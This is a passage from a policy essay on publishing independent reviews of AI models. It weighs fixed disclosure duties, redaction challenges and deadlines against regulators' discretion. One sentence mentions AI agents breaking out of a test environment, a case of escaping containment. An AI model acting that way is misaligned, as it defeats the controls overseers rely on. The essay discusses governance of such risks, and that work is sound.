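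And if the developer repaired the fault before the IVO wrote its report, the report might not include the failure. The IVO has to certify that it omitted nothing material, but it could decide in good faith that a repaired fault isn't material. A rule that each report must list every failure since the previous report, repaired or not, would settle the question. It would also give honest IVOs a record of adverse findings that outsiders could see.

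### Fixed duties or the regulator's judgment

Regulators have good arguments for deciding case by case what to publish. A legislature can't foresee which details will be dangerous. In 2023 nobody would have known how to write a rule about AI agents that break out of a test environment, and a list written today will look dated within a year or two. Companies will also probably tell an official more if they trust that official's discretion, which is one reason bank examinations stay secret. And companies can satisfy a fixed duty to publish with long boilerplate, where a regulator free to choose might have written something short and frank.

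A regulator with discretion can also publish more, and sooner, than a fixed rule would require. If a fault is spreading, officials may need to name the model the same day rather than wait for a 30-day deadline.

Officials who can choose whether to release embarrassing material tend to withhold it. The NNSA blanked out two harmless pages about plutonium. The health department wouldn't name the committee that approved work on dangerous viruses. The White House is withholding seven pages of rules that an official had described as unclassified. No fixed deadline required disclosure in any of these cases, and outsiders had to argue for each release separately.

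Companies' voluntary promises have the same defect. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies welcomed the leading companies' recent commitments to transparency but objected that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI (2026)). They asked for mandatory, independent audits and binding government standards.

Leaving the details to regulators can also mean waiting years for them. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents counted, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The institute was commenting on a plan for mandatory government tests before release. The testers couldn't block a model, and a developer could release it if the testers missed their deadline.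 A short public notice would be most useful in that situation, because otherwise people would assume that a model released after a mandatory test had passed it.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the case for discretion is strongest for technical detail and the case for fixed duties is strongest for everything else. A statute could require the overseer itself to publish, for every review, the version tested, the verdict, any failures and repairs, the limits on its access and a description of the redactions. Officials would decide how much to reveal about the method of attack. They could also delay announcing an unrepaired fault for a limited time, but would have to give someone outside the agency a reason for each delay.

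Readers should also be able to contest a redaction. A scientist who hadn't seen the hidden passage could point out that its description didn't match any permitted ground for redaction, or that the developer had already published the information elsewhere. To keep the reviews manageable, the overseer could hear one consolidated challenge to each report, with a 30-day limit like the one in the FRONTIER Act. Companies would complain about the extra work, and some challenges would be frivolous, but under the bill as introduced, readers who suspect that a developer has hidden too much have to persuade an official to share their suspicion.
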